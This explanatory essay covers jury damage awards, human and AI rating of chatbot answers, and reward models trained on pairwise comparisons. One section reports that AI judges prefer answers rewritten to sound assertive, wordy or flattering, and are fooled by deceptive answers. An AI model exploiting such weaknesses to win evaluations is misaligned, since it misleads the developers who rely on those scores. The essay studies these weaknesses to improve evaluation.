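Here b is roughly the same for everyone, and k_j is a private unit that the juror picks more or less arbitrarily. Suppose one juror would award $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 in three increasingly serious cases, and another would award $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. They agree on the order and the ratios. But if the first juror decides the most serious case and the second decides the least serious, the defendant in the most serious case pays $400,000 and the defendant in the least serious pays $1 million.

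This helps explain how dollar verdicts could correlate at only 0.42 among people who largely agree about blame. Each verdict in a set came from a different jury, with a different mix of private units. A single jury deciding all 28 versions would have used one unit throughout, and its awards would have kept the cases in a sensible order.

Without a unit, people are also prone to anchoring bias, in which their estimates shift toward whatever number they have been shown. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. Awards may become more predictable if every jury hears the same number, but there is no reason to think the plaintiff's demand is a good guide to the right punishment.

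*Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) suggests that the explanation may extend beyond punitive damages to scatter in fines for safety violations and in official decisions about whether a risk is "significant". An essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences applies it to predictions of when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky suspects that many people answer an easier question, such as how hard the problem feels, and then add the word "years".

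### What happened when jurors talked

In a follow-up study, over 3,000 people eligible for jury service watched a videotaped case, read the case materials and privately recorded either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a dollar award. Unlike synthetic jurors, they then met in more than 500 juries of six and deliberated until they agreed.

On the rating scale, discussion made juries that leaned towards severe punishment more severe than their median member, and juries that leaned towards leniency more lenient. Discussion mostly raised dollar awards. Feigenson reports that 83% of the awards above zero were higher than the median of the members' private figures, and Sunstein (2024) reports in *The outrage heuristic* that 27% of dollar verdicts were at least as high as the highest private figure. In a case about a badly built yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury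 award was $1 million. One jury agreed on $15 million, although three of its members had privately favoured $10 million and the other three had favoured $200,000, $300,000 and $2 million.

Averaging can explain some of this increase. A few very large awards pull the average above the median, so a jury that just averaged its members' figures would seem to have become more severe. But averaging can't produce an award higher than every member's private figure. The researchers suggest that on a scale with no top, jurors who argue for more money have an advantage over those who argue for less. In Feigenson's more favourable reading, jurors sensibly raise their awards after hearing good arguments for punishment that they hadn't thought of.

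Discussion made awards less predictable as well as higher. Good arguments might justify the increase, but they don't explain the unpredictability as easily. Relative to the median, real juries' low awards were lower and their high awards were higher than those a computer produced by averaging six private figures. Across the five cases that drew the largest sums, the median jury award was $10 million, but one award in ten was $510,000 or less and one in ten was $29 million or more. The synthetic juries in the first experiment left out discussion, so they probably understate how much real juries would differ on the same cases.

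Juries use discussion to reconcile scattered judgments, as do exam board panels when they set pass marks. Discussion should help when one juror knows something the others don't, such as the contents of a document they overlooked. But no juror knows how many dollars a punishment rating of 5 is worth, so jurors can't correct each other's conversions from ratings to dollars. The unanimous award they reach looks more authoritative than six different figures, but a second jury would be less likely to reproduce it. Discussion shifted juries whose members started close together as much as those whose members started far apart.

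Collecting private numbers from more people reduces the scatter, as the 30-person synthetic juries show, but it doesn't correct the overall level. Even a median from thousands of people would depend on whatever unit the public happens to favour.

### Asking jurors only about blame

Sunstein and colleagues propose that jurors stop choosing dollar amounts. In the most modest version, the jury rates the case on a bounded scale, and the court converts the rating into dollars with a formula fitted to a survey of the public. They tried this on their own data, with separate formulas for medium-sized and large companies. Respondents had rated both kinds of company similarly but had made the large ones pay about twice as much ($1.01 million on average against $0.53 million), so a rating alone leaves out something jurors care about.

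In the typical case, dollar juries missed the public's median award by 2.18 times as much as converted ratings did. For allergy pills from a medium-sized company, using converted ratings reduced the typical error from $913,481 to $402,414, which is still large for an award of about $1 million. The researchers also fitted and tested the formulas on the same 28 versions, so the formulas would probably be less accurate on a new case.

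Most people have little idea how a $2 million penalty affects a company with profits of $100 million a year, and a formula based on the public's awards carries over that poor understanding of dollar amounts. Sunstein and colleagues therefore suggest that the jury could judge only how much punishment the defendant deserves, and experts could convert that judgment into dollars.

They think comparisons would probably work better than ratings. The jury would read perhaps ten reference cases, from mild to appalling, and decide whether the defendant behaved worse than the person in each one. The defendant's rank out of eleven, counting from the mildest, would be the number of milder cases plus one. Their respondents agreed more about the order of cases than about absolute ratings. People who saw only one case also tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. Seeing other cases made serious ones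 look more serious and mild ones milder, though this effect was modest.

Reference cases create their own problems. If they are all terrible, an ordinary wrongdoer looks mild and pays little. Jurors may reject the official order of the cases, and if they learn how the court converts ranks into dollars, they may shift their answers to get the sum they want. American courts have also long prohibited lawyers and judges from telling jurors about other awards, though there is some evidence that this information would help. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others on damages for pain and suffering. Mock jurors disagreed much less when they were given a modulus, which was either the average award for similar injuries, the range of most awards, or the awards in four similar cases.

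Some states have capped punitive damages instead. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps reduce the size of punitive awards but not how often courts make them. A cap sets a maximum, but jurors must still work out what the amounts below it mean.

### No correct award

The experiments measure whether jurors agree, so they can't show whether awards are too high or too low. Jurors who all converted blame into dollars at the same wrong rate would still agree. The average past award in Saks's experiment can make awards consistent without making them right, because it only records what earlier juries chose.

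Economists have a standard for the right amount if the aim is deterrence. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay. If the harm is $200,000 and only one wrongdoer in four gets caught, total damages should be $800,000, of which $600,000 is punitive. Jurors don't reason this way. Sunstein reports experiments in which telling people the probability of detection had no effect on the awards they chose. But this shows an error only if deterrence is the right aim, and Feigenson objects that the law also uses punitive damages for retribution, which has no such formula. Hans (2014) goes further in *Jury Damage Awards as Community Judgments*, arguing that awards express the community's values. Some awards may, but in the Texas experiment a jury's punishment rating reflected the community's typical award slightly better than the jury's own dollar award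 did.

Feigenson also doubts that a correlation of 0.42 is as weak as the researchers suggest, since law-school admission test scores predict first-year grades about equally well. The comparison seems too generous, because test scores and grades measure different things, whereas the synthetic juries answered the same question about the same cases. Feigenson's point about the scales is stronger. Ratings from 0 to 6 leave less room for disagreement than dollar awards do, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.42 exaggerates the difference between judging blame and judging dollars. Theodore Eisenberg and others found that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars.

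All ten cases were personal-injury suits against companies, and jurors might agree more, or less, about other kinds of cases. In a four-county study that Feigenson cites, business disputes accounted for 47% of real punitive awards and intentional wrongs for 36%, while product liability accounted for less than 5%.

Exxon paid for the Texas experiment while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Sunstein and colleagues disclose the funding and state that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. Feigenson reviewed a later book of such studies that ExxonMobil partly sponsored. He judged the main findings reliable despite the sponsorship, but thought the book often presented them with a slant against juries. The correlations are therefore probably sound, but readers have more reason to be wary of the inference that juries shouldn't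 set dollar amounts because they disagree about them, since that conclusion would have suited Exxon.

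## People comparing and scoring AI outputs

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and use the judgments to train new models and to decide which model is better. They can ask people to score one answer at a time, on a scale such as 1 to 7, or to pick the better of two answers to the same question. As with jury awards, no later event shows what score an answer deserved, so most studies of these judgments measure only whether people agree with one another.

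### Why developers prefer comparisons

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that almost every developer trains on comparisons and keeps scores as secondary data. Some developers ask raters for more than a choice between two answers. Anthropic's raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale that showed how much better one answer was than the other and did not allow ties. But developers usually reduce such ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

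Comparisons suit requests that have no correct answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. It is much easier to say which of two such poems is better than to say whether one deserves a 4 or a 5. Comparisons also avoid the problem that jurors had with dollars, since two people who would give an average answer different scores, such as 4 and 6, may still pick the same answer from a pair.

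The psychologists Goffin and Olson similarly argue in *Is It All Relative?* that ratings of employees' performance or of other people's traits are more valid when raters compare a person with others, although researchers in these fields rely almost entirely on absolute ratings. But such research usually measures validity with correlations, which would not reveal that every rating was too high.

### The same material judged both ways

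Bansal and colleagues tested whether scoring answers and comparing them give the same results, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen online workers scored the answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The two methods produced the same winner, or a tie in both, for only 41% of the pairs.

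In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of all pairs, while the formats produced opposite winners in 14%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still weak, since the formats matched in only the remaining 41% of pairs, and randomly shuffling the results would have given a match in 33%.

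These figures don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because different people did the scoring and the choosing. Some later papers get this wrong, including *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). People who made the same kind of judgment didn't agree much either. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the pair equal. Average agreement was 62.7%, but a worker who called every pair equal would have got about 65%. Many of the answers were probably too similar for anyone to rank reliably.

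In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each machine translation in every format. When the translators saw one translation at a time, they marked each error and its severity, and a formula turned these into a score. When they saw two translations of the same text, they chose the better one. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. Zhao's study is the cleanest test of the two formats, although it used paintings rather than AI outputs.

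| Study and material | Judges | Agreement when judging singly | Agreement when comparing | Pairs where the formats differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: chatbot answers | 13 per format, different people | 1.08 points apart on average | 62.7% | 59% |
| Song and colleagues: Chinese to English | Same 3 per text | 0.22 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Song and colleagues: English to German | Same 3 per text | 0.23 | 0.24 | 46% |
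| Zhao and colleagues: paintings | Same 5 per type | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |

The figures for translations and paintings use different measures of agreement, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

Comparing had a clear advantage over scoring for paintings but almost none for translations. Translators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side but still judged each one absolutely, by marking every error. Their agreement was then 0.25 for Chinese and 0.36 for German. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it consistently 68% of the time if they read the translations together, but only 27% if they read them separately.

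The two formats gave different results for more than two translation pairs in five, even though the same trios of translators judged the pairs in both. The gap in time may explain part of this, since the translators made the single judgments in 2023 and the comparisons in 2024. But averaging over many texts removed most of the disagreement. Song and colleagues tested ten pairs of translation systems, and the two formats gave the same winner in nine. In the tenth, the difference between the systems was too small for the comparisons to establish a winner.

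They also rescaled each translator's error scores to the same average and spread, and left out the texts of one translator who marked far more errors than the others. This is reasonable for ranking systems. But if the strict translator was right and the others were too lenient, readers can't tell from the rescaled scores.

In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators both scored and ranked the same AI answers to business decision tasks. Each evaluator's rankings matched their own scores better than they matched other people's, which suggests individuals are fairly consistent across formats. Different people's scores correlated at only 0.29. Yet the ten strictest and ten most lenient evaluators produced consistent rankings of the models.

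### How harmful is an answer?

Ratings of harm are closer to risk estimates than ratings of quality are. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to disabled people, such as a chatbot telling a blind person to check whether an egg is done by touching the hot pan. Four people with relevant experience first rated how harmful 175 prompts were, from 1 to 5. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, but their rankings of the twelve categories of harm correlated at 0.99. As with the jurors, correlating category averages overstates individual agreement.

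The raters then labelled chatbots' answers to these prompts as harmful or safe, with two people judging each answer. They disagreed on 143 of 525 answers. The share of harmful answers would be about 13% if every disputed answer counted as safe, and 40% if every one counted as harmful. A fifth person settled the disputes, which put the share at 23.6%.

| Answers counted | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok-3 | Phi-4 |
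|---|---|---|---|
| Only those on which both raters agreed | 25.8% harmful | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| All, after a fifth person settled disputes | 32.0% harmful | 22.9% | 16.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in both rows. But if a company refused to release any model that gave harmful answers to more than 15% of these prompts, Phi-4 would pass by the first count and fail by the second.

Other studies found better agreement on harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.799 (where 1 is perfect) on how harmful AI outputs were, although raters of one model's outputs often disagreed at the severe end of the scale, where mistakes matter most. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters who disagreed mostly chose neighbouring categories.

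The best evidence that people can use an absolute scale consistently comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which nine people scored 300 AI answers one at a time. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. People agreed on the level of the scores as well as the order. Their averaged scores reached 0.996 on a measure that falls when some people score more strictly than others, which implies about 0.965 for one person's scores. Agreement is easier, though, when some answers are plainly good and others plainly bad.

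A single person's scores can also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of someone who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. This illustration doesn't show how common such swings are.

### What comparisons leave out

If a user asks how to treat an overdose and both answers would kill the patient, a reviewer comparing them still picks a winner, while a reviewer scoring each answer alone could reject both. The comparison is also recorded the same way whether the winner avoids a fatal mistake or only has better punctuation. Asking reviewers how much better the winner is, as Anthropic did, recovers some of this information, but a developer can't tell from a rating of "much better" whether either answer is acceptable.

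Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, used a format that partly solves this problem. Pairs of students read three small models' answers to each of 984 prompts. They gave 0 to any answer that was not harmful and ranked the others from 1 to 3, with 3 the most harmful. The ranks have no fixed meaning, since a 1 marks the least harmful answer in a set scored 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in a set scored 0, 0, 1. Only the 0 has the same meaning in every set, and Atil and colleagues could use it to report that the models gave harmful answers 58%, 61% and 49% of the time. Ranks alone could not have distinguished these models from ones that always gave harmful answers.

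Comparing also takes more work than scoring. Scoring 50 paintings takes 50 judgments, while comparing every possible pair takes 1,225. Zhao and colleagues used only half of the pairs and still had about twelve times as many comparisons as scores. Even when they equalised the number of judgments, their experts agreed more when comparing than when scoring, so the extra judgments don't explain the advantage.

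Zhao and colleagues then combined the formats. They used the comparisons to order the paintings, and they fixed the 1-to-5 scale using "anchors", the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. The anchor scores came from the same experts, so the method gives scores that the experts would recognise, but if all the experts were too generous, the combined scores would be too.

### When AI models do the judging

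Developers also use language models as judges, and when they do, scoring answers one at a time has some clear advantages. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. Four AI judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers, but in only 9% when scoring each one separately.

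In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so the correct result was a tie. The judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. The scores may have been too coarse to register small differences. But when Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs in which one answer broke an instruction and sounded assertive, scores remained a reliable guide to the better answer. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

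Because a computer can check formatting, this test measured whether the order was correct, not just whether judges agreed. It covers only one kind of task and older open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites research in which AI judges were easier to fool with deliberately deceptive answers when they scored each answer on its own.

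AI judges can also be systematically stricter or more lenient than people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments written by people. They used a model in which the odds of a rater choosing answer category k over the category below it are

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

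Here θ is how hateful comment n is, δ is the level of hatefulness that question i requires, α is rater j's reluctance to call things hateful, and τ is the extra hurdle for category k. Estimating α separately lets researchers correct for some comments having stricter raters than others. But as with the Bradley-Terry model, adding 1 to every θ and every α doesn't change the predicted ratings, so researchers can't detect an error that all raters share.

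Sachdeva and Boudol avoided this problem by comparing the AI ratings with a scale built from human ratings. The comments came out in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.916, but the AI models had a much higher threshold than people did for calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Agreement among the AI models did not show that the scale worked. On the question about violence, they agreed well with one another (0.758, where 1 is perfect), even though a higher answer category did not consistently require a more violent comment.

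AI judges may agree with one another because they share the same faults. In Atil and colleagues' study, where a similarity of 1 means identical rankings, three AI judges scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. All three found less harm than the students did. A company that checked one AI judge against another would see good agreement and might underestimate how often its model gives harmful answers. *StereoTales* (2026) found a similar pattern for stereotypes: 23 AI models avoided the highest harm score and typically agreed with one another more than people did. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that AI judges' scores also match human ratings less well when answers are close in quality or when people disagree, which are the cases where a developer most needs a judge.

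### Agreement, correct order and correct numbers

Raters can agree with one another and still all rank AI outputs in the wrong order. Researchers can sometimes check their rankings against an outside standard, as Tripathi and colleagues did with formatting. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the majority choice of eight people matched the reference order for every pair of image captions. But many of the pairs differed widely in quality, which made the task easy, and a careful rater would do worse on closer pairs.

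Checking a risk estimate is much harder. To find the true risk of telling blind people to touch a hot pan, someone would have to follow many who received this advice and count the burns. Developers rarely learn what users did with an answer, and serious harms are so uncommon that even a large study might record only a few.

Harm ratings usually aren't probabilities. A rating of 4 out of 5 for harm doesn't imply any particular number of injuries, so it isn't necessarily wrong if nobody gets hurt. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians marked whether they believed an answer to a question about cancer treatment could be harmful if a doctor relied on it. Their judgments are useful expert opinion, but the study has no patient outcomes to compare them with.

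No published study appears to have asked human overseers to rank AI outputs by risk and estimate each output's probability of causing harm, then checked the rankings and estimates against what happened. The claim that people rank AI outputs well but misjudge their absolute risk therefore rests mostly on evidence from other fields, such as medicine. Studies of AI outputs partly fit the claim, because raters who use different levels of a harm scale can still rank models or categories the same way, but these studies don't show which level is right.

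The closest test concerns whether answers are correct, which researchers can check with an answer key. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read language models' answers and stated how confident they were that each was correct. Their confidence was poorly calibrated, and much worse than the models' own. On multiple-choice questions, people were mainly overconfident, so their estimates implied fewer mistakes than the models made.

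## Reward models trained on comparisons

A chatbot produces far more answers during training than people could judge. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Most reward models learn only from comparisons, so their scores have no fixed zero or unit, as with any Bradley-Terry scale. The zero can also differ from one prompt to the next, a problem that a scale for chess players doesn't have.

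### From choices to scores

The training data consist of prompts (users' requests), two answers to each prompt, and a rater's choice between them. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the standard design, in which an added layer turns the model's internal representation at the end of an answer into a single number. Call this number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. If the rater chose y⁺ over y⁻, training tries to reduce the loss

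$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Reward models trained on comparisons apply the Bradley-Terry model to answers. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the reward model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31, while if it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, and the change is larger when the model assigned the rater's choice a lower probability.

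Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per answer than a tournament provides per player. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons for each chatbot. In the data for a reward model, a typical answer appears in just one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate score for every answer, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. This also lets it score answers that nobody has compared.

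### A different zero for every prompt

Raters almost always compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds an amount c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and chooses a different amount for each prompt. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the amount cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore give no evidence for one choice of c(x) over another. This follows from Wu and colleagues' condition that Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between items linked by wins and losses. Answers to different prompts are never compared, so each prompt has its own scale.

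For example, one user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Both answers recommend mixing bleach with an acid cleaner, which releases chlorine gas, but one also tells the user to open a window. Another user wants a name for a cat and gets two harmless suggestions, one wittier than the other. For both prompts, 73% of raters prefer the better answer, so its score should be 1 higher than the other answer's. The three reward models below fit these choices equally well.

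| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach and acid, with a window open | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| Mix bleach and acid | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| Wittier cat name | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Duller cat name | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under Model A, the better drain answer and the better cat name both score 3, even though the drain answer could put the user in hospital. Model B happens to give the dangerous answers low scores, and Model C gives them the highest scores. Even a million more choices between the same pairs would not show which model is right, and no score indicates that an answer is safe.

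A real reward model uses a single network for every prompt, so these amounts are probably similar for similar prompts. A network that starts from a capable language model may well also score dangerous answers lower. But any such tendency comes from the network's design and starting point, and the raters' choices provide no check on it.

### Uses that survive and uses that fail

Any of the three models can be used to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, since all of them score the open window and the wittier name higher. Any of them also works for a common way of training the chatbot. Wang and colleagues had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and compared each answer's score with the average of the other three. The amount c(x) is in all four scores, so it cancels. Comparing two chatbots' average scores also works if both answered the same prompts.

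Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to find good answers only needs to score them in the right order. The spacing between scores doesn't matter, nor does the accuracy of the implied preference probabilities. They therefore propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

This is right for picking the best answer, but training a chatbot usually aims at a high average score, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2. A chatbot that gives the best answer half the time and the worst half the time averages 1, the same as a chatbot that always gives the middle one. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the first chatbot averages 5 and the second still averages 1. Sun and colleagues' definition of correct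 order also covers answers to different prompts, and comparing answers to the same prompt can't establish that order.

A fixed score cut-off for releasing or refusing answers fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists "Is this generated response safe to display?" among the routine decisions for which software needs a fast and well-calibrated answer. If a developer displayed every answer that scores above 2.5, Model A would let through the drain answer with the open window, and Model C would let through both drain answers and block both cat names. Tracking a chatbot's average score from month to month also fails if users' questions change, because the mix of prompts can raise or lower the average.

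Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score fails in a different way. The arbitrary amounts in the scores cancel when the answers are to the same prompt, but the two scores are still in different units. Suppose answer P leads answer Q by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1 point on harmlessness, so P wins on the total. These gaps mean that 88% of raters found P more helpful and 73% found Q less harmful. If the harm raters had been more careful and 95% of them had picked Q, the harmlessness gap would be 3 and Q would win, even though neither answer had changed. Weighting the harmlessness score doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth, and the comparisons don't show that.

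Picking the best answer is also dangerous when nobody has checked that at least one answer is acceptable. For the drain question, all three models would choose the answer with the open window and send it to the user.

### Ratings against comparisons

If comparisons don't capture how good each answer is on its own, a developer could train the reward model on absolute ratings instead. Wang and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, were the first to compare the two methods on the same prompts and answers. Raters scored two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. One reward model learned to predict the helpfulness rating, and others learned from the choices. The team used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons, to measure how often each model scored the better answer higher.

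| Training method | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, using only who won | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally good at producing the right order, and combining them was slightly better. Comparisons did add detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

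RewardBench can't measure the main difference between the methods, which is what their scores mean, because each test compares two answers to one prompt and any amount c(x) added to both scores cancels. The model trained on ratings gives scores mostly between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"). The best comparison-trained model started from that model, so its scores began on the same scale, but after training on comparisons and a final adjustment of its weights, they ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues advise against reading such a score without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. For filtering training data, they recommend using comparison-trained models only to keep the best of several answers, and rating-trained models also to drop every answer below a cut-off.

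The claim that the rating-trained model's scores are "well-calibrated" is based on evidence that they stay in the right range and correspond to verbal descriptions. This does not show that answers with a predicted rating of 3 have actual ratings that average 3. The dataset also deliberately excludes unsafe material, so the scale measures helpfulness among harmless answers, and a high rating does not mean that an answer is safe.

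How Wang and colleagues cleaned the comparisons also affects the unit of the scores. Agreement between raters was initially moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which raters still disagreed or had no clear average preference, which raised agreement to 0.878. This filtering makes sense if the aim is to teach the model the right order. But the size of a Bradley-Terry gap reflects how consistently people choose, so removing disagreement makes the answers look further apart than raters found them.

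### What preference data can recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the information in comparison data is the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt, for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss will find scores that reproduce these probabilities if such scores exist, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If no such scores exist, training finds the closest available fit.

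In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the trained model's preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The model learned nearly the same scores in both cases, so a developer looking only at the scores would not notice the larger error.

Pukdee and colleagues also derive what a score is in one simple case. If the data contain winners and losers drawn independently for each prompt, the score can be written as

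$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where p₊ is how often answer y appears among the winners and p₋ how often it appears among the losers. An answer that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets log 3, or about 1.1. The formula seems to supply a natural zero, at the point where an answer wins as often as it loses. But that zero depends on the competition. If every answer to the drain question is dangerous, the least dangerous ones mostly win and get positive scores.

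To build comparisons for a reward model, developers often have a chatbot write several answers, then use the best as the winner and either the worst or a random one as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that what the reward model learns depends partly on which comparisons end up in the dataset. Many assume that more answers give better data because the winner will be better in absolute terms, but that account is incomplete.

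The choice of training data also affects how a reward model ranks outputs. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82% of the comparisons right, and two models trained on datasets that emphasise safety got 74% and 75%. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

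*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes a more sceptical view, treating it as unclear whether rewards known only through comparisons have true numerical values or only an order.

It also points out that a reward model can get nearly every comparison right and still lead to choices that are much worse in true reward, for example if its few mistakes are the most harmful ones. The doubt about a true score seems reasonable for poems but is less convincing for harm, because chlorine gas injures some number of people whether or not anyone compares the answers.

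### Calibrated preferences and calibrated risks

When researchers measure the calibration of reward models, they check the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses a standard method, which groups pairs of answers by the predicted probability that the first answer wins, compares each group's average prediction with how often the first answer won, and averages the gaps.

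A reward model can pass this test perfectly without measuring how dangerous an answer is. Models A, B and C all predict that 73% of raters will prefer the drain answer with the open window, and 73% do. All three get the same result because the amount c(x) cancels in a preference probability, just as it does in the loss. *RewardUQ* also counts every pair in both directions, so a model that predicts 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

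Some reward models output a range for each score to show how uncertain it is. Developers can use the range to avoid rewarding answers whose scores are very uncertain, but the zero point of the scale is still arbitrary.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, checked reward models on RewardBench2, where each test has four candidate answers. They turned the scores into a probability that each answer is the best:

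$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest on tests of safety and staying on topic, and weakest on mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an answer. Even on the safety tests, good calibration concerns which of four answers is best. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every probability unchanged.

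Even a reward model's preference probabilities can be quite inaccurate. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model popular at the time differed from their average estimate by 16 percentage points on questions with one correct answer and by 26 points on questions with several. Some of this gap may come from errors in the human estimates.

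### Labelling answers safe or unsafe

One way to give zero a meaning is to ask raters for an absolute judgement alongside the comparison. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, did this for harm. Raters said which of two answers was more harmful and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A "cost model" then learned a score C, which is higher for more harmful answers, from the loss

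$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(z_1 C(x,y_1)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(z_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here y₁ is the answer that the rater found more harmful, and z is 1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison, which scores Models A, B and C equally. The other two terms distinguish between them. Adding 5 to both costs doesn't change the first term, but it increases the other two if the rater labelled both answers safe. Training therefore pushes the costs of both drain answers above zero and the costs of both cat names below zero.

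An answer with a cost score of zero is now as likely to be labelled "unsafe" as "safe", so zero is a poor cut-off for anything serious. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of an "unsafe" label needs a cost score below −4.6. This figure is approximate because the same score also has to fit the comparisons, whose natural unit may differ. The 1% is also the chance that a rater would label the answer "unsafe", rather than the chance that the answer would hurt someone.

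Safe RLHF trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Under this limit, nine safe answers with a cost of −1 can offset one dangerous answer with a cost of 9. A later method, Rectified Policy Optimization, prevents this by applying the limit to each prompt separately. The Peking University group's later dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, adds a grade of minor, moderate or severe to the yes-or-no label for harm.

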